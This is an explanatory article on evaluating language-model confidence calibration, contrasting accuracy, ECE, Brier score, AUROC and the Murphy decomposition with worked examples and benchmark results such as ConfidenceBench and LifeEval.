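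The report should also give the share of responses at each model's most common confidence values, which shows how many ties contribute to a low AUROC. It should leave responses with no readable confidence out of the AUROC instead of filling in a number. The count of these omissions has to appear next to the score because they may not be random, as with GPT-oss-120B.

The most useful figure for comparing an old release with a new one is the difference in their AUROC under each prompt, with an interval from resampling the questions both models answered. A newer model that leads under nearly all prompts probably has more informative confidence on those questions. If the leading model changes from prompt to prompt, each ranking applies only to the prompt that produced it.

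## Why accuracy does not settle the quality of a model's calibration

Suppose model A answers 95% of its questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 95. Model B answers 70% correctly, but gives every correct answer a confidence of 90 and every wrong one a confidence of 40.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| B | 70% | 0.19 | 0.055 | 1 |

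Model A has the better accuracy, ECE and Brier score, yet only model B's confidence shows which answers to check. B gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, and a user can find all the errors by checking the 30 answers with a confidence of 40. A gets 5 wrong, but the user would have to check all 100 answers to be sure of finding them.

Which model is more useful depends on how many answers the user can check. Without any checks, A leaves 5 errors and B leaves 30. With 30 checks, A still leaves an average of 3.5 errors and B leaves none. B becomes the better choice at 27 checks per 100 answers. A user who can check fewer than that is better off with A, even though its confidence is uninformative.

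In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable if only one of them flags its errors. They want developers to publish a calibration score with every benchmark result, and they found none in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a good calibration score doesn't guarantee that a model flags its errors, since model A has a perfect score and doesn't flag its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether a model's confidence scores work as probabilities. That objection is fair for software that has to weigh the risk of acting on a single answer.

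Real models show the same mismatch in milder forms. Across the 80 models that Tao and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was generally low, and close to zero when they measured confidence from a response's wording. On GAIA, newer agents had better calibration without better discrimination. Accuracy is also an unreliable guide to an individual model's calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but Claude Opus 4.5 was comparatively well calibrated with an accuracy of only 41%.

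### The Murphy decomposition

The Brier score combines calibration, discrimination and accuracy in one number. In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to separate them, in what *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first decomposition of its kind. Group the answers by confidence, so that group *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* answers with a confidence of *p<sub>k</sub>*, and a share *a<sub>k</sub>* of them are correct. With *n* answers in total and an overall accuracy of *a*,

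$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence levels, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the model's accuracy. It is largest at 50% and falls to zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

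Model A has only one group, whose accuracy equals both its confidence and the overall accuracy, so its reliability and resolution are both zero. For model B, reliability is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.055, and resolution is 0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
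| B | 0.055 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.055 |

B's resolution cancels all of its uncertainty, so its Brier score consists entirely of calibration error. A user with a sample of graded answers could lower the score to zero by reading 90 as 100 and 40 as 0. No such conversion can improve A's score, because A gives every answer the same confidence.

Because of the uncertainty term, a more accurate model can have a better Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative. If a model gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its Brier score is 0.21 at 70% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, but its AUROC is 0.5 in all three cases.

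ECE can also improve when accuracy rises, even if the model's confidence never changes. A model that always gives 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 at 70% accuracy but only 0.05 at 90%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can produce deceptively low ECEs where accuracy is high.

Resolution is closer to discrimination than the Brier score is, but it differs from AUROC in two ways. It can't exceed the uncertainty term, so a very accurate model always has low resolution. It also doesn't depend on whether higher confidence goes with correct or wrong answers, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. A model that gave 0 to every correct answer and 100 to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution but an AUROC of 0.

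### Similar calibration, different resolution

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the decomposition to compare three ways of measuring confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked each model to choose one of five verbal labels, from "certain" to "no idea". They trained a probe, which is a classifier, on the model's internal activations. They also measured how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed.

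In the full results, the ECEs were 0.036 for the labels, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement. The differences between them are too small to distinguish from chance. Each figure also came from a different set of questions, so the next table covers only the 842 questions for which all three measures were available.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, 10 groups | ECE, 15 groups | Resolution | Brier score |
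|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal labels | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement has twice the resolution of the verbal labels, but its ECE is also about twice as high. Someone who chose a measure by ECE would pick the labels, the least informative of the three. The comparison between the probe and the labels is cleaner because, with ten groups, their ECEs are nearly identical, but the probe's resolution is 1.6 times as high.

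The labels have a low ECE because, after calibration, they stay close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated confidence never exceeds 50%. Ghosh and colleagues compare this to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

Accuracy can't explain these differences, because all three measures score the same questions. However, the questions come from sets of very different difficulty, so some of the resolution may reflect which set a question belongs to. The study shows what ECE can miss, but not whether any model has improved, because it compares measures of confidence rather than newer and older models.

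### ConfidenceBench

The uncertainty term matters most for benchmarks that rank models by Brier score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench from 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models can't learn them in training. There are 50 questions in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, exact words from well-known texts, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

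The researchers ran all the questions three times on 15 models. The prompt asked for an answer and a probability, and explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. When a model refused or gave an unreadable response, they recorded a random answer with a confidence of 25. One human volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table gives averages over the three runs. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and Brier scores. Uncertainty is the Brier score the model would have had if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy. Improvement is how far the model's actual Brier score falls below that, which equals resolution minus reliability.

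| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Uncertainty | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 | 0.062 |
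| GPT-5 mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5 nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.029 |
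| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.012 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Brier score. But both scores round to 0.103, and Opus is ahead only in the unrounded figures. The difference is at most 0.001, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.006 for Opus and 0.012 for Gemini. A fourth run could easily have reversed the order.

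The tie between Gemini and Opus is better evidence that accuracy doesn't settle how well calibrated a model is. Gemini's higher accuracy gave it an advantage of about 0.04, and Opus made up the difference with its confidence ratings. The human volunteer scored within 0.002 of both models, with lower accuracy than either and the largest improvement in the table.

### Size and release date in ConfidenceBench

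In each release, the larger model had the lower Brier score but was also more accurate, so some of its advantage came from the uncertainty term. When models are compared by how much they improved on their uncertainty terms, the larger model is still ahead in the three Claude pairs and between the two Gemini 3.1 models. For Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, the smaller models improved by at least as much as the larger ones. The GPT-5 result needs some caution because nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and the researchers assigned those a confidence of 25.

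ffrench-Constant and colleagues also write that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score despite being newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and neither said much about whether the answer was right. However, Flash-Lite is a small, inexpensive model, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had less than half the Brier score of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

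Claude models' scores improved with every release, falling from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 for Opus and from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145 for Sonnet. Higher accuracy explains only part of this improvement. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for instance, accuracy rose by just 1.5 points.

It is less clear that discrimination improved. ECE fell by half from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, so better calibration could explain much of the lower Brier score. In the Atlas, the Opus line's large gain in AUROC came one release earlier, with Opus 4.5. The two benchmarks used different questions, but their results would be consistent if Opus 4.5 improved discrimination and Opus 4.6 improved calibration.

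ConfidenceBench can't settle this because ffrench-Constant and colleagues report neither AUROC nor resolution. A lower Brier score means that a model's probabilities were closer to the outcomes overall, but it shows better discrimination only if the models are about equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 with high reasoning nearly meet those conditions, and Opus's Brier score is 0.018 lower. This suggests that Opus has somewhat higher resolution, though with only 200 questions the difference could be due to chance.

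A model could have high resolution on this benchmark without recognising its own errors. Suppose a model answers 25% of the unknowable questions and 95% of the others correctly, and gives its confidence as 25% on every unknowable question and 95% on every other question. Its Brier score would be about 0.08, better than any in the table, and its AUROC would be 0.88. Yet it would have recognised only the category of each question, because its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers within a category.

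### The hard–easy effect

Accuracy also affects whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident. Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), whose main analyses were preregistered, found the same pattern in 11 language models.

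They attribute the effect to noise. Confidence tracks difficulty imperfectly, so confidence falls less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A model recognises which kind it has 75% of the time. It correctly answers 80% of the questions it takes to be easy (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%) and 60% of those it takes to be hard. If it gives 80% confidence for the first group and 60% for the second, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

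On a test of only the hard questions, the same model mistakes a quarter of them for easy ones. Its average confidence is then 65% and its accuracy 50%, so it looks 15 points overconfident. On a test of only the easy questions, its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy 90%, so the unchanged model looks 15 points underconfident.

Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Between these two ranges, the actual probability rose by 82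 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

In the extreme case, confidence barely changes with difficulty. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four models to recommend items from three catalogues and rate their confidence. The share of recommendations that were in the catalogue ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%, but average confidence stayed between 67 and 86. All four models looked underconfident on films, where nearly every title existed, and overconfident on toys, where about half did not. Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating the quality of their recommendations rather than the chance that the items were in the catalogue.

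A model's discrimination can stay nearly the same while its calibration gets worse. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on two sets of factual questions. Its accuracy was 72.9% on TriviaQA and 26.7% on the harder EntityQuestions, and its ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.529. Its AUROC fell only from 0.825 to 0.812, although about 10% of the responses on the harder set had no usable confidence. The model ranked its answers almost as well on the harder questions, so comparing ECEs alone would exaggerate how much less it knew about its errors there.

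The same problem affects comparisons between releases, because a test that is hard for an older model may be easy for a newer one. The newer model can then look less overconfident, or even underconfident, without any change in how it judges its answers. A model that makes no errors cannot be overconfident. In Nazzal's pilot, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly and was 21 points underconfident.

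LifeEval largely avoids this problem because the models' guesses were almost equally good. The average probability that a guess fell within the range was 54.2% for the five reasoning models and 52.8% for the six others, out of a possible 56.8%. Yet the average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

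DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 scored similarly, at 53.3% and 54.4%, but each additional point of difficulty increased overconfidence by 0.78 points for V3 and only 0.05 for R1. The task is unusual, however, because the question shows how difficult it is. A model can see that guessing an age at death to within one year is harder than guessing it to within 20, but the wording of a factual question rarely indicates so clearly that the model's answer may be wrong.
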